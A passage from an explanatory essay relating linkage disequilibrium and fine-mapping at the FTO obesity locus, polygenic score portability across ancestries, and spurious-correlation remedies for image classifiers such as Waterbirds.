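The assay takes a variant out of its normal place in the genome and tests whether it changes the activity of a nearby gene in one type of cell. Many variants may do that without affecting the risk of psychiatric illness, so this result does not show that fine-mapping missed 438 causes. Conversely, the assay would miss a variant that affects risk through a different type of cell or without changing gene activity. Fine-mapping starts from the disease and the assay starts from a molecular mechanism, so a variant that passes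 both tests has stronger support than one that passes either alone. Li and Zhou report that the two methods agree better in regions where LD is simple, as expected if LD causes some of the disagreement.

Fine-mapping and laboratory experiments also work well in sequence, since no laboratory can test every variant in every relevant cell type. In a study of blood traits that Li and Zhou describe, researchers combined fine-mapping with data on gene regulation to select 543 stretches of DNA across 254 regions. They then disrupted each stretch in cells that develop into red blood cells, and linked 134 of them to the genes they control.

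## The FTO obesity region: other populations and genome editing

In 2007, several research groups found that variants in *FTO*, a gene on chromosome 16, were associated with body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). Each copy of the risk allele is associated with a BMI about 0.35 points higher, or roughly one extra kilogram for someone 1.75 metres tall. No other common variant known in the following years had as large an effect on BMI.

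The association did not identify a cause. Claussnitzer, Kellis and colleagues (2015) count 89 common variants in the region that are in strong LD in Europeans, with an r² of at least 0.8, spread over about 47,000 letters of DNA. *Genetics of Obesity and Type 2 Diabetes in African Americans*, a review, reports an r² of 0.967 between two markers, rs9939609 and rs7202116 (the "rs" numbers are catalogue numbers for variants). A large enough European study could rule out candidates whose r² with the cause is near 0.8, but not those whose r² is close to 1. Geneticists also could not look for a variant that damages a protein, because none of the 89 alters one. They lie in introns, the parts of a gene that a cell cuts out before it makes the protein.

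### What a marker loses in another population

A causal variant should affect the trait wherever it occurs, unless something else about the population changes its effect, but a marker's apparent effect depends on local LD. Suppose the causal allele is on a share p of chromosomes and the marker allele is on a larger share q, and every chromosome with the causal allele also has the marker allele. Then p/q of the chromosomes with the marker allele carry the causal allele, so the marker's apparent effect per allele is p/q times the causal allele's effect.

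In Europeans, the risk alleles at most of the well-known *FTO* markers have frequencies just over 40%, so p/q is near 1 and these markers all appear to have the full effect. LD is weaker in African populations. *A Systematic Mapping Approach of 16q12.2/FTO and BMI* (Peters, North and colleagues, 2013) tested 3,756 variants in and around *FTO* in 20,488 people. The table compares some of the results with the values the p/q rule gives if rs1421085 is the cause and has an effect of 1.11%.

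| Variant | Allele frequency in African Americans | Measured change in BMI per allele (95% confidence interval) | Change expected from p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| rs1421085 | 0.12 | 1.11% (0.49 to 1.72) | 1.11% |
| rs1558902 | 0.12 | 1.13% (0.46 to 1.80) | 1.11% |
| rs9930506 | 0.22 | 0.66% (0.19 to 1.14) | 0.61% |
| rs17817449 | 0.39 | 0.37% (−0.02 to 0.77) | 0.34% |
| rs8050136 | 0.44 | 0.42% (0.03 to 0.82) | 0.30% |
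| rs1121980 | 0.47 | 0.35% (−0.02 to 0.73) | 0.28% |
| rs9939609 | 0.52 | 0.04% (−0.33 to 0.41) | 0.26% |

All the expected values fall within the measured intervals. A marker loses more of its effect when its allele is more common among chromosomes without the cause. The fit doesn't show that rs1421085 in particular is the cause, because any variant usually inherited with it in African Americans would fit about as well.

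The strongest association in the study was with another variant, rs56137030, at 1.35% per allele. In Europeans, 103 other variants have an r² above 0.5 with it, but in African Americans only 28 do. Peters and colleagues concluded that rs9939609, one of the best-known markers, was probably not the cause. Six of the remaining 29 candidates were in DNA that probably regulates genes, and the researchers named rs1421085 as the most compelling one to test in the laboratory.

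This list is less exact than a credible set. The cut-off of 0.5 doesn't give a probability that the list contains the causal variant, and the correlations came from reference groups of only 61 African Americans and 65 European Americans. The study also had less power than a European study of the same size, because the risk allele is rarer in African Americans (12% against 41%) and their BMI varies more (a standard deviation of 6.4 against 4.2). A study needs about five times as many African Americans as Europeans to measure the same effect equally well. It can still be useful, because weaker LD can help more than a larger sample in separating the causal variant from its proxies.

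A marker can also fail to replicate for reasons unrelated to LD. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* (Dattani, Howard and colleagues, 2022) lists low power and differences in environment or genetic background that change a variant's effect. It also warns that a significant result in one study may not differ significantly from a non-significant result in another. For rs9939609 the difference is clear, because a European study found an effect of 1.25% per allele and the upper end of the African American interval is 0.41%. Differences in diet or genetic background are unlikely to explain this, since rs1421085 had roughly its full effect in the same people.

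Data from Asian populations narrowed the list of candidate variants a little further. *Systematic Fine-Mapping of Association with BMI and Type 2 Diabetes at the FTO Locus* (2014) sorted the associated variants into seven clusters by LD and tested nine representatives in Japanese, Vietnamese, Sri Lankan and Chinese samples of up to 26,109 people. Comparison with results from other populations left 25 candidates, fewer than in any earlier *FTO* study.

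### Combining populations in one model

These studies compared populations by filtering lists. SuSiEx and MESuSiE, two programs from 2024, instead analyse the populations together, using an extended form of the SuSiE algorithm and a separate LD table for each population.

SuSiEx assumes that each signal comes from the same variant in every population, though the size of the effect may differ. This allows a variant's Bayes factors from the separate populations to be multiplied. Suppose the cause has an expected z-score of 6 in a European study, and a marker has an r² of 0.99 with it. By the formula for two variants in the previous section, the typical odds in favour of the cause are 1.2 to 1. In a second study, of people with African ancestry, the cause has an expected z-score of only 4, too weak to count as a discovery alone, but its r² with the marker is 0.5. The typical odds from that study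 are 55 to 1, and the two studies combined give about 65 to 1. Doubling the European sample instead would give 1.4 to 1.

The multiplication is misleading if the populations have different causes. MESuSiE therefore lets each signal be shared or belong to one population only. In Li and Zhou's catalogue of methods, this difference appears in the priors on effect size. SuSiEx uses a normal distribution, while MESuSiE uses a mixture of multivariate normal distributions, which can include components for shared and population-specific effects. Because MESuSiE allows more possible explanations, it should need somewhat more data to reach the same certainty when the causes really are shared.

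Neither model can separate variants that are in perfect LD everywhere. Claussnitzer and colleagues report that rs1421085 and rs1558902 are in perfect LD in multiple populations, and their effects in African Americans were nearly identical. Similarly, machine-learning methods that look for relationships holding in every environment can't separate a proxy from the causal feature if the proxy accompanies it in all of them.

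### From a variant to a gene

Even a PIP of 1 for rs1421085 would not show which gene the variant acts on. The associated region lies inside *FTO* ("fat mass and obesity associated"), so researchers first assumed that the variant acts on *FTO*, and experiments seemed to support this. Church, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *A Mouse Model for the Metabolic Effects of the Human … FTO Gene*, found that mice with a mutation in their own version of the gene had less fat and used more energy.

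But an experiment like this changes the gene, which the human variants may not do. There are also other genes near the region, and *Extensive pleiotropism and allelic heterogeneity mediate metabolic effects of IRX3 and IRX5* (Sobreira, Joslin and colleagues, 2021) notes that independent studies have implicated most of them in the control of body weight.

In 2014 geneticists reported that the region touches the start of another gene, *IRX3*, about half a million DNA letters away. DNA folds inside the cell, so an *enhancer*, a stretch of DNA that raises a gene's activity, can act on a distant gene. The region also touched the start of *FTO*, so contact alone could not show which gene the region acts on. In human brain samples, however, the variants linked to obesity were associated with the activity of *IRX3* but not *FTO*. Mice without a working *IRX3* weighed 25 to 30% less than normal, mostly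 because they had less fat.

The *FTO* research therefore involved two separate proxies. The marker rs9939609 stood in for a causal variant because of LD, and the nearest gene stood in for the gene acted on because of an assumption about distance. Studying other populations helps with the first proxy but not the second, because an association between genotype and BMI doesn't show which gene mediates the effect. Similarly, a researcher may correctly locate the part of an image that drives a classifier's output but misidentify the feature by naming it after the most obvious thing there.

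### Editing one letter

Claussnitzer and colleagues tried to find the variant, the gene and the type of cell together. They grew fat-cell precursors from 100 healthy Europeans, 52 with two copies of the risk haplotype and 48 with none. Maps of regulatory activity in 127 cell types showed that the region contains an unusually long enhancer in fat-cell precursors. Two of the eight genes within reach, *IRX3* and the related *IRX5*, were more active in precursors from people with the risk haplotype. *IRX5* is more than a million letters away. The difference didn't show in whole fat tissue, where precursors are a minority of the cells.

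This evidence was still observational, and LD still applied, because the two groups of donors differed across the whole haplotype. To choose one variant, the researchers scored the candidates by how well the pattern of regulatory sequences around them had been conserved during evolution. The variant rs1421085 scored highest. Its usual letter is T, and its risk allele is C.

They then changed that letter with CRISPR–Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence so that a cell can rewrite it, and left the rest of the haplotype as it was:

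- **T to C**, in cells from a donor without the risk haplotype. The activity of *IRX3* and *IRX5* doubled, reaching the level in carriers. When the researchers edited the same cells back to T, it fell again.
- **C to T**, in cells from a donor with the risk haplotype. The activity of both genes fell to the level in non-carriers. The cells' basal metabolic rate rose by a factor of 4 and their heat production (*thermogenesis*) by a factor of 7.

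When the site has a T, a protein called ARID5B binds there and represses the two genes. A C disrupts the binding site. Consistent with this, the C-to-T edit lowered the genes' activity only when ARID5B was present. Directly reducing the activity of *IRX3* or *IRX5* in carriers' cells also raised thermogenesis about sevenfold, which links the genes to thermogenesis without editing the variant. On this account, carriers' precursor cells more often become white fat cells, which store energy, and less often beige ones, which burn it.

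The researchers used genome editing to make a distinguishing example, a chromosome with C at rs1421085 and the non-risk letter at rs1558902, because none of the populations had one. Changing the letter at rs1421085 back was also a useful check, since any accidental damage elsewhere in the genome would have remained.

The experiment is a limited test of what causes obesity. Each kind of edit used cells from one donor, and the outcome was heat production in a dish. A sevenfold change in heat production is hard to compare with a change of about 1% in BMI. The edits show that rs1421085 matters, but they don't rule out effects from the other 88 variants.

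### More than one causal variant

Sobreira and colleagues, including Claussnitzer, tested 87 neighbouring variants with an r² above 0.8 in a massively parallel reporter assay, using mouse fat-cell precursors and mouse neurons. For five variants, the two alleles differed in how strongly they activated a gene. A second type of assay confirmed four of the five in fat-cell precursors and two of those four in neurons. All four lie on the same haplotype, and the risk allele of each increases activity.

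If this is right, the region has no single causal variant. People inherit the four variants together, so an association study measures their combined effect. SuSiE would probably treat them as one signal and divide the probability among them, although each contributes. The credible set would still be correct, because it is only meant to contain at least one causal variant. But the PIPs would be misleading, since a PIP of 0.25 would look like doubt about a variant that does have an effect. A model trained on examples in which several relevant features always occur together would have the same problem. Sobreira and colleagues caution, however, that the long-cultured cell lines in their reporter assays may behave differently from cells taken directly from a body.

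Their results also extended the explanation from fat to the brain. When they deleted a 20,000-letter stretch of mouse DNA containing the corresponding region, *IRX3* and *IRX5* became less active in fat-cell precursors and in the embryonic hypothalamus, a part of the brain that controls appetite. Neither effect appeared in the adult tissues. Another neighbouring gene, *RPGRIP1L*, also became less active in the hypothalamus, so it may contribute too. Mice without *IRX3* had a weaker preference for sugar, and among 118,950 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe, the C allele of rs1421085 was associated with preferring sweet food to salty. The 2026 review *Genetic architecture of obesity and advances in precision pharmacotherapy* also describes *IRX3* and *IRX5* as acting in both fat and the brain.

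### Disputes over the gene and the direction

Later animal experiments also found that changing the site of rs1421085 has an effect, but the effects differed between experiments. Laber, Forcisi and colleagues (2021), in *Linking the FTO obesity rs1421085 variant circuitry to cellular, metabolic, and organismal phenotypes*, deleted 82 letters around the corresponding site in mice, which included none of the correlated variants. In precursor cells from fat under the skin, the activity of *IRX3* fell to 65% of normal and that of *IRX5* to 71%. *FTO* did not change in any tissue they examined, and nothing changed in the hypothalamus. Males on a high-fat diet gained slightly less weight, while females and males on a low-fat diet showed no difference. These results support the idea that the site acts on *IRX3* and *IRX5* in fat. However, *IRX3* became more active in precursor cells from fat around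 the internal organs, and deleting 82 letters does not reproduce either human allele.

In *The rs1421085 variant within FTO promotes thermogenesis and is associated with human migration* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues made a more exact change by replacing the single letter in mice. They used two techniques in case one had side effects, and made a third line with the change only in brown fat, the tissue that newborns and rodents use to keep warm. In all three lines, mice with the C allele produced more heat and gained less weight on a high-fat diet, whereas the 2015 account predicts that they should burn less energy. The most consistent change was in *FTO* itself, which was moderately more active in every line, while *IRX3* was clearly more active in only one. Blocking *FTO* in the edited brown fat cells removed much, but not all, of the extra heat production.

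Zhang and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how much brown fat a body has. When they removed the main pad of brown fat from the edited mice, the animals lost their protection and appeared to gain more weight than controls. Most human adults have far less active brown fat than newborns. In a meta-analysis of human studies, the risk allele was associated with slightly lower birth weight, and with higher BMI only from about the age of eight. A dependence on brown fat would reconcile the mouse results with the human association, but it doesn't explain the conflict over heat production in human cells.

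Other studies of those cells disagree. *Human abdominal subcutaneous-derived active beige adipocytes carrying FTO rs1421085 obesity-risk alleles exert lower thermogenic capacity* (2023) supports the direction of effect that Claussnitzer and colleagues reported, but comparing donors can't isolate rs1421085, because donors who differ there usually differ at neighbouring variants too. *IRX3 Promotes the Browning of White Adipocytes and Its Rare Variants are Associated with Human Obesity Risk* (2017) reports that *IRX3* helps turn white fat cells into heat-producing ones, the reverse of what the 2015 account requires. The evidence that rs1421085 is a functional variant is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any one gene, tissue or direction of effect. Even when an intervention rules out LD as an explanation, its result may hold only for the cells, species and diet tested.

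Even rs9939609, the marker that lost its association with BMI in African Americans, may have a biological effect of its own. In *An obesogenic FTO allele causes accelerated development, growth and insulin resistance in human skeletal muscle cells* (2025), researchers edited its risk allele into human stem cells and grew them into muscle. *FTO* activity rose, and the cells matured and aged faster. A variant can thus be a marker for one trait and a cause of another, just as grass is a proxy for the label "cow" but a causal feature for the label "pasture".

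## Predictors trained on genomes: where the comparison is literal

The *FTO* studies tried to explain a single association. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the associations of many variants, whether or not anyone knows which ones are causal. It is a model fitted to data with real LD, so its proxy features are markers in the geneticist's sense.

### How a score uses markers

A person's score is a weighted sum:

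score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_M x_M

Here x₁ is the person's number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of the first variant's counted allele, and w₁ is that allele's estimated effect from a genome-wide association study. Researchers usually measure accuracy by R², the share of the trait's variation that the score accounts for in people outside the original study. *Leveraging functional genomic annotations and genome coverage to improve polygenic prediction* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an R² of 0.40 for height and 0.16 for BMI in a Dutch cohort.

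Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, ran association studies in 313,284 UK Biobank participants of European ancestry and kept the variants that passed the usual significance threshold. They then took the variant with the strongest association, discarded any other within two million letters that had an r² above 0.01 with it, and repeated this with the remaining variants. This procedure does not test whether a variant is causal. In a region with a dozen near-copies of the causal variant, one of the copies will usually have the strongest association by chance, so most of the scores' weight probably falls on markers.

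In the simulations, the scores' accuracy came entirely from markers correlated with the causal variants. The researchers used real genotypes to simulate traits with 1,000 to 10,000 causal variants, then deleted those variants before running the association study. The scores still predicted the traits because a marker accounts for r² times as much variation as its causal variant does. With an r² of 0.9, the loss is only 10%.

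The loss can be larger in another population. Wang, Guo and colleagues give the example of a marker whose r² with the cause is 0.8 in the original population and 0.6 in a second one. The marker accounts for 25% less variation in the second, even if the cause has the same effect in both.

A whole score can lose more predictive power than its average marker, because its weights stay fixed. Suppose a score consists of two equally weighted markers in different regions, each with a correlation of 0.9 with its own cause. In a new population, the first correlation is still 0.9 but the second is zero. The second marker adds only noise, and the score's R² falls to a quarter of its original value. Refitting the weights would raise it to half the original value. If the second correlation were −0.9, the two markers' contributions would cancel and the score would not predict the trait, although each marker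 would still carry as much information about its cause as before.

A score's accuracy also depends on allele frequencies, for causal variants as well as markers. One variant with a large effect on LDL cholesterol has a frequency of 3% in Europeans and 16% in people of African ancestry, so it accounts for more of the variation in the second group. Wang, Guo and colleagues found that their LDL score was 40% as accurate in people of African ancestry as in Europeans when it included this variant, and 16% as accurate when it didn't. Even a score made entirely of causal variants would therefore differ in accuracy between populations, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a score relies on markers.

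### Accuracy in other populations

The relative accuracy of a score is its R² in one group divided by its R² in Europeans. To estimate how much of the loss in accuracy comes from LD and allele frequencies, Wang, Guo and colleagues calculated the relative accuracy expected if the groups differed only in these, then divided the predicted loss by the observed loss. Since the causal variants are unknown, they treated every variant that was near a scored variant and had an r² above 0.45 with it as a possible cause.

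They applied this to eight traits and diseases. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (Alemu, Young and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to about 50 traits and to scores that use 2.9 million variants each. The table gives both sets of averages for the UK Biobank.

| Ancestry | Relative accuracy, Wang, Guo and colleagues | Relative accuracy, Alemu and colleagues | Loss explained by LD and allele frequency, Wang, Guo and colleagues | Loss explained by LD and allele frequency, Alemu and colleagues |
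|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 72% | 54% | 37% | 25% |
| East Asian | 64% | 31% | 57% | 33% |
| African | 24% | 28% | 86% | 83% |

In both studies, LD and allele frequencies explain most of the loss in people of African ancestry. For the two Asian groups, they explain only a quarter to a third of the loss in the newer study. The rest may come from differences in environment, in causal effects or in heritability (the share of a trait's variation due to genetic differences). These percentages are not strict shares of the loss. For LDL cholesterol in people of African ancestry, they were above 100% in both studies, because the score did better than expected from LD and allele frequencies.

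Accuracy also depends on the kind of trait. In African ancestry, Alemu and colleagues found an average relative accuracy of 36% for blood measurements but 12% for cognition and education, which probably depend more on social conditions. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026) reports 3.8% in an American cohort.

Some of the loss comes from confounding. Alemu and colleagues also tested scores whose weights came from comparisons within families. These comparisons remove most of the effects of ancestry and upbringing because a child inherits one of each parent's two alleles at random. For BMI in people of African ancestry, relative accuracy was 34% with the family-based weights and 5% with the ordinary ones. This suggests that the ordinary BMI score relies partly on proxies for people's circumstances, like the hospital token in the X-ray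 example, rather than for a nearby cause. However, BMI was the only trait with a clear difference, and the family-based scores were usually less accurate overall because their samples were smaller.

Training on several populations helps but hasn't closed the gap in accuracy. *A multi-ancestry polygenic risk score for body mass index* (2026) presents a score that combines data from five ancestry groups and accounts for 9.9% of the variation in BMI in Europeans, 7.2% in South Asians and 2.6% in people of African ancestry.

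### Different LD or different causal effects

People with both European and African ancestors allow a more direct test, because their chromosomes contain segments from both. *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes* (2025) introduces ANCHOR, a method that computes separate scores from a person's European and African segments. Both kinds of segment are in the same body and environment. If the environment or the rest of the genome changed the causal effects, the European segments would predict less well in these people than in Europeans. If LD and allele frequencies were responsible for the loss of accuracy, only the African segments would predict less well.

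The researchers applied weights from 343,047 white British people to 8,003 UK Biobank participants with African ancestry. Across 53 traits, the European segments kept 98% (± 7 percentage points) of their predictive power, while the African segments had only about a third. This is strong evidence that the causal effects are similar on average and that the loss of predictive power comes from the markers.

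The ANCHOR result conflicts with some earlier work, including a study of 26 traits that estimated a correlation of only about 0.5 between causal effects in the two groups. The ANCHOR researchers suspect that the conflict comes from differences in how the methods scale genotypes, but they have not confirmed this. All their participants lived in Britain, so effects could differ more between countries. *Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions* (2025) shows that the effects of individual variants can change with a person's overall ancestry even when average effects are equal.

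### Variation within a population

Ancestry groups have no sharp boundaries. In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained polygenic scores on white British people and applied them to 36,778 patients in Los Angeles. For each patient, they measured the genetic distance from the centre of the training data and estimated the score's accuracy. Across 84 traits, the average correlation between distance and estimated accuracy was −0.95. Even among patients of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the nearest tenth.

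The scores themselves also shifted with distance, sometimes in the wrong direction. Patients more distant from the training data tended to have fewer neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, but higher scores for neutrophil count. Part of the reason is a variant that strongly affects neutrophil counts in people of African ancestry. It is rare in Europeans, so it was left out of the training data.

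Ding and colleagues calculated their accuracies with a formula that assumes causal effects are the same in everyone. *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead compares predictions with measured traits in 69,500 people. Genetic distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in squared error for height. For most of the 15 traits studied, an index of neighbourhood deprivation explained more of this variation than genetic distance did.

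The 0.51% figure weakens the earlier result less than it seems to. Suppose a score accounts for 20% of a trait's variation in half the population and 5% in the other half. The average squared error is then 0.80 of the trait's variance in the first half and 0.95 in the second, but individual errors vary so much by chance that knowing a person's group would explain only about 0.4% of the variation in squared error. A figure this small is therefore possible even when a score loses three-quarters of its accuracy between groups. The comparison with deprivation is more informative, since chance affects both measures equally. It suggests that a score can work better in some parts of a population than in others even when the population is genetically uniform.

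Wang, Lin and colleagues also found that the pattern differs between traits. For white blood cell counts, accuracy fell almost to zero in groups only a short genetic distance from the training sample. They suggest that variants affecting immunity change quickly as populations encounter different diseases. If so, the causal effects themselves may differ between populations, and replacing markers with causal variants would not restore the lost accuracy.

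### Giving more weight to likely causes

If markers are responsible for much of the loss, moving weight from them to causal variants should help most in the populations where LD differs most. Zheng and colleagues tested this with SBayesRC, a program that combines association data with 96 annotations, such as whether a variant alters a protein or lies in DNA conserved by evolution. Annotations can support giving more weight to one of two variants even when the two are in perfect LD in a population, which association data from that population cannot do.

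This works only if the list of variants is nearly complete. If a causal variant is missing, a marker takes its place, as in fine-mapping, and the model uses the marker's annotations instead. Within Europeans, expanding the list from one million variants to seven million raised accuracy by 2.8%, adding annotations to the shorter list raised it by 3.2%, and doing both raised it by 14.2%. Many methods still use the shorter list. *Leveraging global genetics resources to enhance polygenic prediction across ancestrally diverse populations* (Pain, 2025) restricted every method in a broad comparison to that list.

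The gains from doing both were larger in other populations, at 16.0% in South Asian, 22.6% in East Asian and 33.7% in African ancestry. This is the expected order if the program is shifting weight towards causes. But these gains are relative to a low starting accuracy. If a score was 25% as accurate in African ancestry as in Europeans, gains of 33.7% in African ancestry and 14.2% in Europeans would raise that ratio only to about 29%.

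Rakowski and Lippert (2026), in *Multiple instance fine-mapping*, compared 13 ways of choosing variants, including fine-mapping programs, neural networks and plain p-values. For each of 20 traits, they took the top variant from each block of correlated variants in a European study and tested the resulting score in five non-European groups. Their own neural network did best, with an average R² of 0.042, but two other methods reached 0.040. The network was significantly better in 15% of comparisons with other methods and significantly worse in 3%. Its advantage was largest in people of African ancestry.

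The fine-mapping programs did better when Rakowski and Lippert divided the weight in each block among the top five variants. A simple calculation shows why this might help. Suppose each region has a causal variant and one marker that are indistinguishable in the original population but have a correlation of 0.5 in the new one. A score that picks one at random in each region keeps about 56% of its accuracy, while a score that splits the weight equally between them keeps 75%. When fine-mapping can't identify the cause, dividing the weight among the whole credible set is therefore safer than picking one variant.

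### Neural networks trained on DNA sequence

Another kind of predictor, the *sequence-to-function model*, is a neural network that takes a stretch of the DNA sequence itself as input and predicts laboratory measurements, such as how active a gene is in a particular type of cell. Enformer, Borzoi and AlphaGenome are well-known examples.

Researchers usually train these networks on the reference genome, a single standard human sequence. Each training example pairs a different stretch of it with measurements from that stretch. LD is a correlation across people, so one sequence cannot contain any. To estimate a variant's effect, a researcher runs the network on the same stretch with each allele and compares the predictions. This intervenes on the network's input by changing only one letter.

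The networks can still learn other proxies, because some sequence patterns tend to occur together across the genome. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test for this. Researchers insert a pattern into many randomised sequences and average the network's predictions, so that nothing else consistently accompanies the pattern. Randomising the sequences breaks up associations in the test inputs, much as recombination does in chromosomes. The test shows which pattern drives the network's prediction, but not whether the same pattern affects the gene's activity.

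Avoiding LD also has a drawback. Nagai and colleagues report that these networks predict well on stretches of the genome held out from training, but their predictions for genetic variants are inconsistent. The stretches in the training data differ from one another at most of their letters, whereas two people's copies of the same gene may differ at only a few. A network can therefore learn which genes are active without learning which of two alleles makes a gene more active.

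Training on the genomes of many people would supply the missing comparisons, but it would also reintroduce LD. If two variants were in perfect LD, a network could respond to either one, and testing it on new people from the same population wouldn't reveal which. Testing it on genes outside the training data is more demanding, because a rule about where a protein binds to DNA may apply to a new gene, while a particular marker at one gene has no counterpart there.

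Rakowski and Lippert use this difference to train a network on association data without knowing which variants are causal. They collected results from more than 13,000 association studies and grouped correlated variants into blocks. The network scores each variant from the 512 DNA letters around it, and each block takes the highest score among its variants. Training pushes that score up for blocks with an association and down for variants without one. The network can learn to recognise causes by comparing blocks, even if a cause and its markers are inseparable within a block, provided that causes in different blocks have similar surrounding sequences and markers do not. Two features can thus have an r² of 1 in one part of the data and still be separable if the model represents them in terms that also apply to other parts.

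*Training Flexible Models of Genetic Variant Effects from Functional Annotations* (Amin, Potapczynski and Wilson, 2025) puts LD into the training objective instead. Its network, DeepWAS, predicts how large a variant's effect is likely to be. Training uses a table of correlations to convert these predictions into the associations a study should observe, including those of markers, and compares them with the associations actually observed. Larger networks fitted the data better than small ones when trained this way, but not when trained with a common shortcut that ignores how neighbouring associations vary together because of LD.

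### When a marker is good enough

A score can predict a trait within a stable population without using the causal variant. If a marker's r² with the causal variant is 0.99, using the marker loses only 1% of the variation that the causal variant would account for, while identifying the causal variant can take 17 times as much data. Stronger LD makes two variants harder to separate, but it also makes the choice between them matter less for prediction.

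All this depends on r² staying the same. LD between close neighbours changes over thousands of generations, much longer than any score will be in use. The people receiving the score can change much faster, for instance when a hospital adopts a score developed in another country. Its doctors can find out whether the score still works without knowing the causes, but they need to test it on their own patients. A photo classifier that relies on grass may likewise work well as long as its pictures come from the same source, but that source can change much faster than recombination changes LD.

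How accurate a score must be also depends on its use. A screening programme with a safe treatment needs a score that identifies most of the people who have the disease (high recall). If the treatment is risky, it matters more that most of the people identified have the disease (high precision). For type 2 diabetes, Wang, Lin and colleagues found that precision stayed roughly constant at medium and large genetic distances while recall generally rose, a difference that a single figure such as R² would not show.

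A marker is not enough to decide what to change. Editing it would not alter the risk of disease, and a drug aimed at the gene it seems to implicate might have no effect. High accuracy in the original population does not rule out these failures.

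## Image classifiers that rely on background or colour

Photographs don't come with a list of features, so researchers often study proxies by building datasets in which they set the correlation between the causal feature and the proxy. Two of these datasets, Waterbirds and Coloured MNIST, became standard tests after 2019. We can calculate r² for both, and only Waterbirds resembles LD.

### Waterbirds

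Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. A classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. The background is either water or forest. In the training set, about 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background, while in the test set each kind appears equally often on both. *ExMap* (2024) lists the training counts:

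| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

Let A be a waterbird and B a water background. Then P(A) = 0.232, P(B) = 0.259 and P(AB) = 0.220, so D = 0.160, D′ = 0.93 and r² = 0.75. The 240 examples that distinguish the bird from the background, because they have only one of A and B, make up 5% of the data.

An r² of 0.75 would not be much of a problem for a geneticist, since many of the candidate variants at *FTO* had an r² above 0.8 with one another. The label also depends only on the bird, with no noise, so an ordinary regression with one column for the bird and one for the background would give the background a weight of exactly zero.

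A neural network gets pixels instead of columns. Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, an image network already trained on the large photo collection ImageNet, and trained it further on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, by minimising the average error. It classified 97.3% of test photos correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four groups. (The average weights the groups by their share of the training set, so the matching groups dominate it.)

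But the network classified every training photo correctly, including all 240 distinguishing examples. A regression with two columns can fit those examples only by moving weight from the background to the bird, whereas a network with millions of parameters can also memorize them without learning a rule that works on new birds. The mathematics of LD therefore measures how much information the distinguishing examples contain, but does not predict how much of it a network will use.

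### Changing the weight of each group

The simplest remedy is to sample the four groups equally often during training. Each group then makes up a quarter of the training sample, so P(AB) = P(A)P(B) and D is zero. A photo of a waterbird on land is drawn 62 times as often as one of a landbird on land. This removes the correlation without any new photographs, but the network still has only 56 different photos of waterbirds on land to learn from.

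Sagawa and colleagues proposed group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which aims to minimise the loss in the worst group instead of the average loss. After each training example, the algorithm raises the weight of that example's group, by more if the loss was high, and then updates the network in proportion to the new weight. This works well only if something prevents the network from fitting the training data perfectly, such as a strong penalty on large network weights or stopping training early. When the network fitted every training example, group DRO reached only 76.9% accuracy in the worst group, because no group had any loss left to reduce.

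*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a method that retrains only a network's last layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, the network's internal features, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of these for each class. The researchers first trained the whole network in the ordinary way, then replaced the last layer with a new one fitted on a small set of held-out photos in which the four groups were equally common. The table compares the methods on Waterbirds.

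| Method | Source | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Sagawa and colleagues | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Equal sampling of groups | Sagawa and colleagues | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Ordinary training | Kirichenko and colleagues | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| Retraining the last layer | Kirichenko and colleagues | 94.2% | 92.9% |

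The two results for ordinary training differ by 11 points in the worst group, so small gaps between methods from different papers mean little. All three remedies lower average accuracy by a few points, as expected when a classifier gives up a proxy that is right 95% of the time. These figures date from 2019 to 2022 and come from one older type of network, so they don't measure how current image models perform.

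Equal sampling is not always enough. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, words such as "never" are a proxy for contradiction. Equal sampling scored 64.8% in the worst group on this dataset, slightly below ordinary training at 66.4%, while group DRO scored 77.7%.

These methods also need someone to name the proxy and label it in at least some of the data, though the label can be imperfect. In a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair and the proxy was gender. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick", which served as a marker for gender, and added four irrelevant attributes. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% using the gender label and 37.8% for ordinary training.

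*Just Train Twice* (2021) presents a method that needs no group labels for the training photos. It uses one network to find probable exceptions, then trains a second network with more weight on those examples. Kirichenko and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 86.7%, though its developers tuned it using group labels on separate photos.

### What the last layer showed

Changing only the last layer works surprisingly well, given that the earlier layers come from a network that relies on the background. To find out what those layers had learned, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Waterbirds and tested each on ordinary test photos and on birds against a plain grey background.

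| Birds on matching background in training | r² between bird and background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test photos | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | about 0.75 | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 1 | 38.4% | 94% |

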